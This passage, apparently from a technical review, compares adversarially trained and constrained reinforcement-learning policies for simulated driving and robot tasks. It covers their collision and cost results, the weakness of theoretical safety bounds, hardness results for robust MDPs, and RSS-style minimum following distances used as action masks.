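The consistency penalty helped in Car-Run and somewhat in Drone-Run, but in the other four tasks it left the cost about the same or raised it. How training uses the attack matters more here than which attack it uses. The penalty was first trained with the attack that changes the robot's actions most. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training with the maximum-cost attack, the cost in Car-Circle was still 91, ten times that of the policy with a cost limit under the same attack, and in Ant-Circle the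 robot failed to learn the task at all.

In Car-Run, adversarial training lowered the average reward in clean conditions by only 10–11%, from 561 to 506 when training used the maximum-cost attack and to 498 when it used the maximum-reward attack. The robot now keeps some distance from the limit. When the maximum-reward attack speeds up the policy trained with the maximum-cost attack, its reward rises from 506 to only 549, still below the 561 that the ordinary policy earns without an attack. Keeping this distance reduced reward more in the other tasks, where training with the maximum-cost attack lowered clean reward by 12% in Ant-Run, 24% in Drone-Run, 35% in Ant-Circle, 40% in Car-Circle and 56% in Drone-Circle.

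The policies trained against the maximum-cost attack met the cost limit of 5 under that attack in all six tasks, but exceeded it in five tasks under the maximum-reward attack, which has the same perturbation size. The search for the maximum-cost attack had again missed some of the worst disturbances. Policies trained against the maximum-reward attack did better, but they also exceeded the limit in three tasks under one attack or the other.

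Xu and colleagues compared TCRL with Liu and colleagues' method, trained against the maximum-cost attack, on ball and car robots, again without road traffic. They also built a new attack that limits how much the disturbance can change between steps, so errors can build up as they do when a sensor drifts. The table gives the average cost per run.

| Task | Maximum-cost attack: Liu and colleagues | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL | Drifting attack: Liu and colleagues | Drifting attack: TCRL |
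|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 6.6 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each method does better against the attack it was designed for. The largest improvement claimed for TCRL is a cost about 190 times lower than that of a policy trained on random noise, measured on Car-Run under the drifting attack. In the same test, the cost is 0.36 with Liu and colleagues' method and 0.18 with TCRL, and both robots stay within bounds almost all the time.

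Xu and colleagues also removed each part of TCRL in turn. The cost constraint accounted for nearly all of the safety. Without it, the cost under the drifting attack rose from 1.6 to 27.6 in Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 in Car-Run. Without the two constraints on the reward, the cost stayed below 3 in every task, and the main effect was that the robots earned less reward.

### IGCARL and the unprotected left turn

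IGCARL (October 2025) applies both kinds of constraint to a driving task. Its adversary, described earlier, earns a reward only for collisions and plans its disturbances over several steps. Like CARRL's adversary, it picks a target acceleration and searches for the false observation that brings the policy closest to that target, but it can do this at every step.

The policy maximises its usual reward for speed minus collisions, subject to two constraints:

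C1: average of [ minimum of Q₁(o, π(o)) and Q₂(o, π(o)) ] ≤ 0.01

C2: average of ( π(o) − π(o + δ) )² ≤ 0.01

The adversary uses two networks, Q₁ and Q₂, to estimate how many collisions will follow if it aims for a given acceleration. C1 requires the estimated risk to be low for the acceleration that the policy would choose on the true observation. Fan and colleagues argue that without C1, a policy trained on false observations may misinterpret true ones. C2 is the policy-consistency constraint. Each constraint has its own multiplier, updated by the rule given above.

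Neither constraint directly limits collisions under attack. Together they do so indirectly, because an action close to a safe one is often safe too. If K is the steepest rate at which risk rises as the acceleration changes, then

risk of the attacked action ≤ risk of the undisturbed action + K · (change in acceleration)

K is small on an open road but large when the car must either stop before the junction or get clear of it, because a slight change can then decide whether it crashes. C2 also limits only an average. If actions run from −1 to 1, as Wei and colleagues scale them, a policy that is perfectly steady for 29 steps can change its acceleration by about 4.2 metres per second squared on the thirtieth and still meet the threshold.

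Taking the smaller of two estimates weakens C1. The practice comes from algorithms that maximise a reward, where the policy favours actions whose value the network overestimates, and using the smaller estimate protects against that. When the networks estimate risk instead, the smaller estimate is the optimistic one. Suppose they estimate the risk of an action at 0.005 and 0.03. The smaller value is below the threshold of 0.01, even though their average, 0.0175, is above it. If each estimate is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the smaller one is too low by about 0.011 on average, which is more than the threshold itself. Taking the larger estimate would be more cautious, but Fan and colleagues do not test it.

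There are two other reasons not to read the threshold as one crash in a hundred. The adversary's learning algorithm adds a bonus for varied actions to Q₁ and Q₂, so they don't measure collision probability alone. The multipliers also change slowly, with a step size of 0.00005, and training lasts 3,000 drives of at most 30 steps. If the multiplier for C1 starts at zero and updates once per step, even a constant estimated risk of 0.2 would raise it only to about 0.86 by the end of training, which is less than the collision penalty of 1 already in the reward.

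The table shows the percentage of each policy's 200 test drives that ended in a collision, and its average speed in clean conditions. SAC-Lag, which has a cost limit, and FNI were again trained without an adversary.

| Method | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Clean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 58.70 | 96.50 | 99.00 | 13.05 |
| SAC | 0.00 | 0.60 | 64.62 | 93.50 | 13.11 |
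| TD3 | 22.30 | 34.40 | 45.25 | 76.50 | 13.04 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.00 | 1.40 | 83.25 | 92.33 | 13.12 |
| FNI | 0.00 | 9.60 | 49.75 | 93.00 | 12.76 |
| DARRL | 1.50 | 2.50 | 42.75 | 31.83 | 12.78 |
| IGCARL | 0.00 | 4.00 | 25.50 | 12.83 | 12.57 |

A cost limit does little to prevent crashes under attack when training contains no attacks. SAC-Lag, which was trained this way, never crashed in clean conditions, but at ε = 0.05 it crashed in 92% of drives, hardly better than SAC without the limit. IGCARL crashed in 12.83% of drives, compared with 31.83% for DARRL. IGCARL drove only 4% slower than SAC-Lag in clean conditions, so low speed probably does not explain most of the difference.

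The headline result is a relative improvement of at least 27.9% in success rate. At ε = 0.05, IGCARL succeeded in 87.17% of drives and DARRL in 68.17%, a gain of 19 percentage points. The 27.9% minimum holds only for the two larger perturbation sizes. At ε = 0.01, IGCARL succeeded in 96.0% of drives, slightly fewer than DARRL's 97.4%, and plain SAC did better than both.

IGCARL's collision rate, like DARRL's, is lower at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.03. Fan and colleagues may have trained a separate policy for each size, and training with larger disturbances may have worked better. If they tested the same policy at both sizes, its true worst-case rate at 0.05 is at least 25.5%, because any disturbance allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05.

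The experiment also doesn't show how much the constraints contributed. Fan and colleagues illustrate each constraint with one traffic scene, in which the car crashes without the constraint and brakes with it, but they don't report collision rates for IGCARL without one or both constraints. The gain over DARRL could come mostly from training against an adversary that plans ahead, especially since the test adversary is of the same kind. Further tests with random noise and one-step gradient attacks measured only the change in acceleration, which C2 already restricts during training.

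### The same baseline in two papers

DARRL's clean collision rate was 1.5% in Fan and colleagues' tests but 18.33% in Wei and colleagues' tests, although both used the same manoeuvre, simulator, speed limit, traffic density and reward, and the two research groups overlap. Results for at least one other method also differed between the two sets of tests.

| Clean collision rate | Fan and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
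|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SAC | 0.00% | 10.83% |
| TD3 | 22.30% | 12.67% |
| SAC-Lag | 0.00% | 3.67% |
| FNI | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DARRL | 1.50% | 18.33% |

Part of the variation comes from differences between training runs. DARRL's 1.5% has a standard deviation of 3.35 points, which is exactly what five runs produce if four never crash and the fifth crashes in 7.5% of drives. In that case, a single run would most likely have shown no crashes in clean conditions. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If both papers used five runs, the difference of 16.8 points is about 4.5 times its standard error. The set-up probably differed as well, perhaps in the training settings or the implementation of DARRL. The papers list different batch sizes, 128 in the first and 64 in the second.

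Figures from the two papers therefore shouldn't be ranked together. At ε = 0.05, CARRL had a collision rate of 4.40% and IGCARL had 12.83%, but CARRL faced an adversary that could attack only five times per drive. SAC-Lag crashed in 51% of drives with that limit on the adversary and 92% without it.

The discrepancy also affects comparisons inside each paper. IGCARL leads DARRL by 19 points at ε = 0.05, only slightly more than the 17-point difference between DARRL's clean results in two implementations. A fairer test would run every method from shared code with the same simulator settings, tune each with equal effort, and train a new adversary against each finished policy.

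## How much a limit on expected cost guarantees

Experiments show only how a policy performs against the adversaries tested. A mathematical guarantee could cover every allowed adversary, and several theorems provide one for policies with a limit on expected collision cost. The strength of these guarantees depends on what the limit permits and on the numbers used in the theorems.

### What an average permits

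Without discounting, a limit d of 0.01 permits an average of one crash per hundred drives, and all of those crashes can happen in the same conditions. A policy that never crashes in clear weather but always crashes in fog meets the limit if one drive in a hundred takes place in fog.

Limiting the average cost also limits how common very bad drives can be. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that a drive's cost reaches k is at most d/k, where d is the limit on the average. In the robot tasks described earlier, the limit was 5 per run, and the ordinary Car-Run policy reached a cost of 184 under attack. A policy could reach that cost once in every 37 runs and still meet the limit, provided the other 36 runs had zero cost.

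Discounting weakens the limit further, because a late collision counts for less than an early one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 30 counts as 0.75 of a collision, so a limit of 0.01 on expected cost allows the policy to crash at that step in 1.3% of drives. At step 300 a collision counts as 0.05, and the same limit allows crashes in 20% of drives.

### Why the best policy sits at the limit

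The policy that drives fast in 5% of drives showed how mixing can use up a whole crash allowance. Liu and colleagues turn the same idea into a general proof by contradiction. Suppose the best permitted policy had an expected cost C_best below d. A tempting policy has a higher return and a cost C_tempt above d. At the start of each drive, a weighted coin could decide which of the two policies drives, choosing the tempting one with probability

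α = (d − C_best) / (C_tempt − C_best)

The average cost of this mixture is exactly d, so it is permitted, and its average return is higher than that of the supposedly best policy. This is a contradiction unless the best policy's average cost is already d.

The argument requires the policy to remember the coin toss for the whole drive, which is impossible for a policy that responds only to its current observation. Liu and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because in most environments the costs of the available policies vary continuously and some ordinary policy has a cost exactly at the limit.

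Training does not always find the best policy, though, and not all the trained robots reached the cost limit of 5. In four of the six tasks, their cost without an attack was 1.3 or less. The Car-Run policy had a cost of only 0.2 but was still the most vulnerable of the six, probably because a robot can run just below the speed limit at almost no cost, and a slight misreading then puts it above the limit at nearly every step. Staying well below the cost limit therefore does not guarantee a safety margin, which depends on how close the policy comes to dangerous situations, even when it never enters one.

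### A bound for attacked observations

Liu and colleagues make the same point with a bound on the damage from a single false observation. If no step costs more than 1, then

added cost ≤ 2Lε · ( p + γ/(1−γ) )

As before, L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. Liu and colleagues conclude from p that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The other term in the brackets covers all later steps, on the assumption that one wrong action could make every one of them unsafe.

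With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 × (p + 99). It is 9.9 if the car cannot reach an unsafe state in one step and 10.0 if it can be certain to reach one. Keeping a distance changes the bound by only 1%, because p covers just the next step.

The earlier bound for an attack on every observation is no more informative with these values. With d = 0 and p near zero, it is about 20,600, but the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

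Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it equals d when there is no attack or when the policy ignores its observations, but this shows only that the bound is exact in those two cases. Lε must be under 0.0025 for the bound to fall below 100, and under about 0.0000005 for it to guarantee a cost of at most 0.01. At ε = 0.05, the 0.01 guarantee requires a policy that barely responds to its observations.

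Much of this looseness comes from the proof. When Lε is 0.05, a false observation changes the policy's action with a probability of at most 5% at each step. Over a 30-step drive, the attack therefore has at least a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of changing nothing, so it can raise the crash probability by at most 79 percentage points. The same reasoning limits the discounted cost of an endless drive to 84 instead of 20,600. These guarantees are still weak. To keep the increase in crashes below one per hundred 30-step drives, Lε would have to be about 0.0003.

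Neither calculation helps with a deterministic policy, which outputs a single acceleration for each observation. L compares probabilities, and even a slight change in such a policy's output moves all the probability from one action to another. L is therefore infinite unless the policy's output is the same for every observation. A useful bound for this kind of policy would have to depend on how much the acceleration changes and how much that change increases the danger.

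### A bound for real traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes a theorem, called a "worst-case safety certificate", that extends a cost limit from simulated attacks to real roads. If a policy's expected cost is at most d in the traffic that ADV-0's adversary generates, and no step costs more than 1, then

cost in real traffic ≤ d + ( √2 · γ/(1−γ)² ) · √D

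D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's paths and those of the original generator, which learned from recorded driving. At a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem multiplies √D by about 14,000. Since the cost cannot exceed 100, the theorem is informative only if √D is below about 0.007, or D below about 0.00005.

An adversary that close to ordinary traffic could shift at most half a per cent of the probability from some paths to others, so it would hardly be adversarial. An adversary that always chooses the worst of 32 equally likely paths has a divergence of ln 32, or about 3.5, which is some 70,000 times too large.

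ADV-0's set-up allows a much tighter bound than the published theorem. The adversary chooses one path per drive, so if two traffic models differ in a share q of their probability, their crash rates can differ by at most q. A standard inequality limits q to √(D/2), where D is the divergence between the models. A divergence of 0.02 would therefore add at most 10 percentage points to the crash rate. The published theorem is weaker because it counts the difference between the models again at every step and assumes that each difference affects all later steps.

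Even if D were zero, the certificate could not guarantee a lower expected cost than the policy has under attack. ADV-0's policies had an average cost of 0.60 per drive against its own attacks. The average was 0.48 in recorded traffic, which is less hostile, but this drop was measured and does not follow from the theorem.

The proof also substitutes the original generator for real traffic, on the grounds that a model trained on a large set of driving logs is a high-fidelity approximation. The bound has no term for the error in that approximation. If the model and real traffic differed in 0.5% of their probability, accounting for the difference by the theorem's own method of proof would add 99 to the bound, which is nearly the maximum possible cost. Such an error is likely in the dangerous situations that matter most because, as the paper's introduction explains, aggressive cut-ins and similar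 dangers rarely appear in recorded driving. A model trained on few examples of them may misrepresent how often they happen and how they unfold.

### When return and cost have different worst cases

The bounds so far apply to a policy that training has produced. Training may also fail to find a good policy, even when one exists and the limit is well chosen.

With a Lagrange multiplier λ, training maximises R − λC. In a single environment this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the reward and cost at each step combine into one number, r − λc. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) examines policies that must cope with several environments. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a formal model of a series of decisions, such as those in a drive.) If dense traffic gives the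 worst return and a wet road gives the worst collision cost, the combined score uses the return from one environment and the cost from another, so the usual proof that the multiplier leads to the best permitted policy no longer works.

Suppose driving 1 metre per second faster would raise the return in dense traffic by 2 points and the collision cost on a wet road by 0.1. When λ is 20, the gain and the penalty cancel, since 2 − 20 × 0.1 = 0, and training stops adjusting the speed. Stopping is correct if the policy is already the best available, but the two can also cancel when a quite different way of driving would be better.

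Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues built a small example of this, with four situations, two actions and two environments. One policy always takes action 1 and another always takes action 2. For both policies, the first environment is worst for the main objective and the second is worst for the constraint. Shifting the second policy slightly towards action 1 improves the objective in the first environment and worsens the constraint by the same amount in the second. The two gradients cancel in every situation, so training that reaches the second policy stops there, although the first policy has a better combined score. In a slightly modified version of the example, the second policy scores better than every similar policy, so training returns to it even from a slightly different policy.

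Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues prove that when each step costs between 0 and 1, the trapped policy's combined score can be worse than the best one by 3γ/(16(1−γ)). At a discount factor of 0.99, this gap is 18.6, on a scale where the total discounted cost of a drive is at most 100. A better penalty weight λ does not necessarily help, because the policy can get trapped even at the value of λ that the method is looking for.

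Liu and colleagues' training avoids this conflict by measuring return and cost under the same attack, so the policy faces only one environment while that attack stays fixed. But their method does not measure how low the return could fall under a different attack, and its multiplier updates are only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that beats similar ones but may not be the best overall.

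### A guarantee that its own researchers withdrew

The 2024 paper proposed a way to avoid the conflict. Its method sets a target for the main objective, then compares how far the policy misses that target with how far it violates its worst constraint. Training reduces whichever is larger, so it never adds two gradients together. An outer loop tightens or relaxes the target until it finds the best one the policy can reach within the constraints. In randomly generated problems with five constraints and at most seven situations, the method quickly found policies that met the constraints, while Lagrangian training failed to do so in some settings.

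The paper also claimed to give the first proof that such a method always comes close to the best permitted policy. That proof is wrong, and the paper now opens with an erratum that withdraws the main result.

The mistake concerns policies under which two environments tie for the worst. The proof treated choosing one of the two environments' gradients as equivalent to averaging them. But if the gradients are −1 and 1, each has a size of 1, while their average is 0. The gradients can therefore cancel whenever there is a tie, which the method was meant to prevent. The erratum does not affect the example in which Lagrangian training gets stuck.

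*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains the error and gives an example of a trap that needs no constraint. The example is abstract, but a driving problem can have the same structure. In environment A, a hazard and a parking space are both on the left of the road, and in environment B both are on the right. A parked car is safe, but if it drives off, it hits the hazard at a cost of 1 and continues on the other side. A car already on the other side can drive on safely. The policy's input includes which side the car is on, but not which environment it is in.

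The table gives the expected discounted cost of four policies. The discount factor is 0.9, and the car starts on the left in 45% of drives, on the right in 45%, and at the hazard in 10%.

| Policy | Environment A | Environment B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Park with probability 1% when on the left | 0.505 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Park with probability 1% on either side | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
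| Always park | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Parking occasionally is worse than never parking, because it keeps taking the car back to the hazardous side. Parking permanently is much better than either. Training that starts from "always drive" and makes small changes will therefore stay at "always drive", which has five times the lowest cost. If the environment were known to be A, training could escape by first learning to park on the left, which lowers the cost slightly in A. But the same change raises the cost in environment B by much more than it lowers it in A.

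Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy for problems of this kind is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They translate 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a choice of policy, so a fast method for finding the policy would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The result holds even under a common simplification called sa-rectangularity, in which the adversary can choose the worst response to each combination of situation and action independently. This simplification usually makes the problem manageable when there are no cost limits. With several limits, it is NP-hard to come within about 0.49 of the best policy at a discount factor of 0.99, or even to decide whether any policy meets all the limits. The theorem covers problems with any finite number of limits, so it does not show how hard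 the problem is with a single limit on collisions. If the adversary instead chooses from a list of complete environments, it is NP-hard to come within 48.5 of the best policy even without cost limits, where the maximum possible cost is 100.

These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular driving problem may be much easier. The 2026 paper also identifies conditions under which small changes do lead to the best policy. One is that every policy has a single worst environment, which a penalty for moving away from ordinary traffic, similar to the one in ADV-0, can ensure. That result applies to a single worst-case score without separate limits, and its upper bound on the number of updates needed includes a factor of 1/(1−γ)¹⁸, which is 10³⁶ at a discount factor γ of 0.99.

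### Finding a policy and checking one

A manufacturer needs a policy that is safe enough and still useful, not necessarily the best possible one. Checking a given policy is often far easier than finding the best one. If the list of environments is finite, the manufacturer can check a policy by calculating its expected cost in each environment and taking the highest. In the parking example, two short calculations show that "always drive" has a worst-case expected cost of 0.505, even though training may never get from there to 0.100.

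Checking can also be fast when the list of environments is infinite, provided the adversary chooses each response independently. The calculation starts with a rough estimate of the future cost from every situation, then repeatedly updates each estimate by assuming the worst allowed response, until the estimates settle. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, proves that a related method is efficient for two common limits on how far the probabilities may move, but shows that the check is hard for some others.

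Similarly, Liu and colleagues show that finding the worst observation attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem, in which the attacker's action is the false observation it shows the policy. Standard methods can solve this problem exactly when it is small and has a finite number of situations.

When an environment's responses depend on one another, as when a wet road lengthens every braking distance at once, checking a policy can be as hard as searching for one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that checking a fixed policy is NP-hard for one family of such environments, although the papers that introduced the family had claimed the check was manageable.

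A developer can't list every situation that could occur in real traffic, so they have to estimate the expected cost from test drives. The estimate holds only for the adversary used in those tests.

A failed search is harder to interpret than a failed check. If training under attack never produces a policy that meets the cost limit, the adversary may be too strong for any policy to meet it, or training may be stuck, as in the parking example, even though a safe policy exists. Deciding whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard in general, so there may be no practical way to tell which has happened.

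## Enforcing a minimum distance by blocking unsafe actions

A minimum following distance avoids much of this difficulty because a car can check it at every step from a few measurements, without estimating an average over whole drives. The designer needs a formula for the distance and a way to make the policy maintain it.

### The distance formula

The best-known formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a worst case on a single lane, in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates until it reacts, then brakes with only a stated minimum force. The gap must be large enough for both cars to stop without touching.

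Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s².

1. While reacting, the rear car travels 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 metres and speeds up to 31 metres per second.
2. A car that brakes at a rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the rear car needs another 31²/8 = 120.1 metres.
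3. The front car stops after 30²/16 = 56.25 metres.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 metres. In general,

d_min = max( 0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B) )

where v and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the highest acceleration during it, b is the rear car's minimum braking and B is the front car's maximum braking. Changing one value at a time shows which assumptions matter most.

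| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 | 19.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 2 | 199.3 m |
| Reaction takes 1 second | 102.8 m |
| Front car is stationary | 135.4 m |

The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop. That is enough to rule out a collision when the front car brakes harder than the rear one, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, yet the gap still shrinks by 1.9 metres before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed. A designer who assumes that the rear car brakes harder has to check that case separately.

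When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must carry out the "proper response" defined in RSS, even though a crash may not be coming. During the reaction time, the car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

This rule makes the distance safe. The gap must shrink to d_min before a car can hit the one in front. From that moment, the proper response keeps the car within the worst case that the formula covers, so it stops in time. If the gap recovers, the same argument applies the next time it becomes too short. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, also requires the car to respond whenever the distance is unsafe.

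The proof covers only collisions with the car ahead. A car surrounded by other cars cannot stop them from driving into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim only for a car that never causes an accident.

Regulators have used a simpler formula. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, sets the minimum distance by multiplying the car's speed by a minimum time gap from a table. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore it at the next opportunity, without harsh braking except in an emergency, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. The original regulation covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, according to a copy of an amendment on MarkLines. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the following distances for higher speeds as in line with traffic rules. The RSS values above amount to a time gap of 1.8 seconds at 60 km/h and 2.6 seconds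 at 108 km/h. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that its system is safe enough, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls a safety-case approach. According to the United Nations (2026), the draft will count as adopted unless countries object within six months of the formal notification.

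### A cost, a mask or a barrier

A designer can add the distance to adversarial training as a constraint on the number of steps where the gap is below d_min. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the expected number below a limit while the adversary tries to raise it. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) similarly includes the RSS distance in the reward for an agent that generates dangerous test scenes. The constraint affects what the policy learns, but it does not block unsafe actions on the road.

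Before the policy chooses an action, an action mask sets the probability of each action that the rule forbids to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 0.5, keeps its speed with probability 0.2, and brakes, moves left or moves right with probability 0.1 each. If the gap is too short and the mask blocks acceleration, the probability of keeping speed rises to 0.4 and the other three rise to 0.2. The policy then brakes only one time in five, even though the gap is too short.

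A barrier condition limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. If d is the gap and h = d − d_min is the margin, the condition is

(rate of change of h) ≥ −ω · h

where ω is a positive constant. Wang and colleagues' cooperating cars obey a condition of the same form, but there a network has to learn the safety score, whereas here the margin follows from the distance formula.

The car's acceleration u affects the margin mainly through d_min. At 30 metres per second in the example above, each extra metre per second of the car's own speed adds ρ + (v + aρ)/b = 8.25 metres to the required distance. Each metre per second that the front car loses adds v_f/B = 3.75 metres. If u_f is the front car's acceleration, then

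rate of change of h = (v_f − v) − 8.25u + 3.75u_f

Suppose ω is 0.5 per second, so that a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. When both cars hold the same speed, the condition then allows the car behind to accelerate at up to 5/8.25 = 0.6 metres per second squared. At a margin of zero, it allows no acceleration. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared when the margin is zero, the car behind must brake at 30/8.25 = 3.6 or harder. The required braking is below the 4 assumed in the formula at any speed, so a car that can brake at 4 can always satisfy the condition, but a car that can only brake at 2 cannot.

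A safety filter can enforce the minimum distance by replacing each proposed acceleration with the nearest permitted one. If the adversary trains against the filtered policy, it has to look for failures that the filter does not prevent.

| Form of the rule | Effect in training | Does it act at every step on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | penalises short gaps, including those the adversary causes | no, the policy can still choose any action |
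| Action mask | removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses | yes, but it only rules actions out |
| Barrier condition in a filter | changes the acceleration before the simulator applies it | yes, and it can require braking |

### RRL-SG: an adversary and a mask together

*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) combines adversarial training with an RSS mask in a method called RRL-SG, for robust reinforcement learning with safety guarantees. The car drives on a simulated motorway in SUMO and has five actions: accelerate at 1.47 metres per second squared, brake at 2, move left, move right, or keep its current state. It observes 15 numbers, including the distances and relative speeds of the six nearest vehicles.

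The adversary is a network that produces two disturbances. Δo shifts the observation so as to change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence D. Δd represents changes in how the surroundings behave and consists of five probabilities, one per action. The adversary chooses both to minimise

J = −(1 − α) · D( π(s), π(s + Δo) ) + α · Σ Δd(a) · Q(s, a)

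where Q(s, a) is the estimated return after action a, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term falls when Δd puts more probability on actions with poor estimated returns. The policy maximises its own expected return plus a multiple of J, so it learns to keep D small. The other disturbance affects it only through the estimates of future return. During training, neither disturbance alters the simulated drives. The car acts on true observations, and the adversary enters only when the networks update.

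The mask uses a version of the distance formula from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, who designed it for systems that assist human drivers. Sudden hard braking can itself cause a crash from behind, so in this version the braking builds up gradually:

D_min = vT + ½a₀T² − jT³/6 + (v + a₀T − ½jT²)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here a₀ is the car's acceleration at the start, j is the rate at which braking builds up (the jerk), and T is the time until braking reaches b. With both cars at 30 metres per second, a₀ = 0, j = 4 metres per second cubed and the same braking rates as before, T is 1 second. The car travels 29.3 metres while its speed falls to 28 metres per second, then another 98 metres before it stops, so D_min is 71.1 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, and a half-second delay at constant speed would add 15 metres.

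At each step, the mask applies four rules:

- If the gap ahead is too short, the car may not accelerate.
- If the gap behind is too short, it may not brake.
- If the gap to a vehicle ahead or behind in the left lane is too short, it may not move left.
- The same rule applies to the right lane.

For lane changes, the mask multiplies D_min by a factor greater than 1, because the formula treats a lane change as instantaneous, but gaps can shrink during the change. The 2017 RSS paper has a separate formula for sideways distance, but the mask does not use it. No rule blocks keeping the current state.

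### Results

He and colleagues trained five policies with each method in normal-density traffic and tested them at three densities. OARL is the 2022 lane-change method that limits how much a disturbance may change the policy's choices. D3QN, PPO and SAC are ordinary learning algorithms. The table gives the average number of collisions per ten drives. A drive ends at the first collision, so the maximum is ten.

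| Method | Light, no attack | Light, attack | Normal, no attack | Normal, attack | Dense, no attack | Dense, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 0.68 | 3.70 | 1.02 | 4.68 | 2.84 | 6.24 |
| PPO | 0.88 | 7.86 | 1.32 | 9.02 | 4.24 | 9.92 |
| SAC | 0.06 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 4.14 | 0.72 | 6.42 |
| OARL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.18 | 1.58 |
| RRL-SG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In dense traffic without an attack, OARL crashed in 22% of drives and RRL-SG in none. RRL-SG averaged 30.9 metres per second and OARL 31.7, so low speed does not explain the difference. Plain SAC also crashed less often than OARL in these conditions, possibly because it drove more slowly, averaging 25.8 metres per second.

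OARL suggests that a policy can make consistent choices under attack and still be unsafe. Attacks barely changed its choices, and in dense traffic it crashed slightly less often with them than without. But it still crashed in about one drive in six. As in the left-turn example, the reward gave the policy little direct incentive to avoid collisions. At 30 metres per second, a crash deducts only 0.8 points from a step worth 0.87.

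The policies also took a test they had not trained for, merging onto a motorway in dense traffic.

| Method | Successful merges, no attack | Successful merges, attack | Speed, no attack (m/s) | Speed, attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 98% | 87% | 18.3 | 9.6 |
| PPO | 98% | 91% | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| SAC | 96% | 94% | 14.8 | 10.0 |
| OARL | 100% | 99% | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| RRL-SG | 100% | 100% | 24.1 | 24.0 |

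All the methods merged well when they were not under attack, so they differed most clearly in speed. RRL-SG drove about 40% faster than OARL and was at least as successful.

These comparisons do not isolate the mask's effect, because RRL-SG also differs from OARL in its learning algorithm, in how it finds disturbances, and in having an adversary that acts on the dynamics. He et al. did not test RRL-SG without the mask or OARL with it. The mask is still the most likely cause of the drop to zero, because it is the only one of these differences that refers to distance. RRL-SG also crashed far less during training, which also suggests that the mask is responsible, since it works before the policy has learned anything.

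The results under attack are harder to interpret because the attack is designed to change the policy's choices, not to cause collisions, and because its effect also depends on whether the mask reads the true distances or the disturbed ones. RRL-SG's choices hardly changed, with an average divergence of about 10⁻¹², compared with about 10⁻³ for OARL in dense traffic. This may be because the policy almost always tries to accelerate and relies on the mask to stop it.

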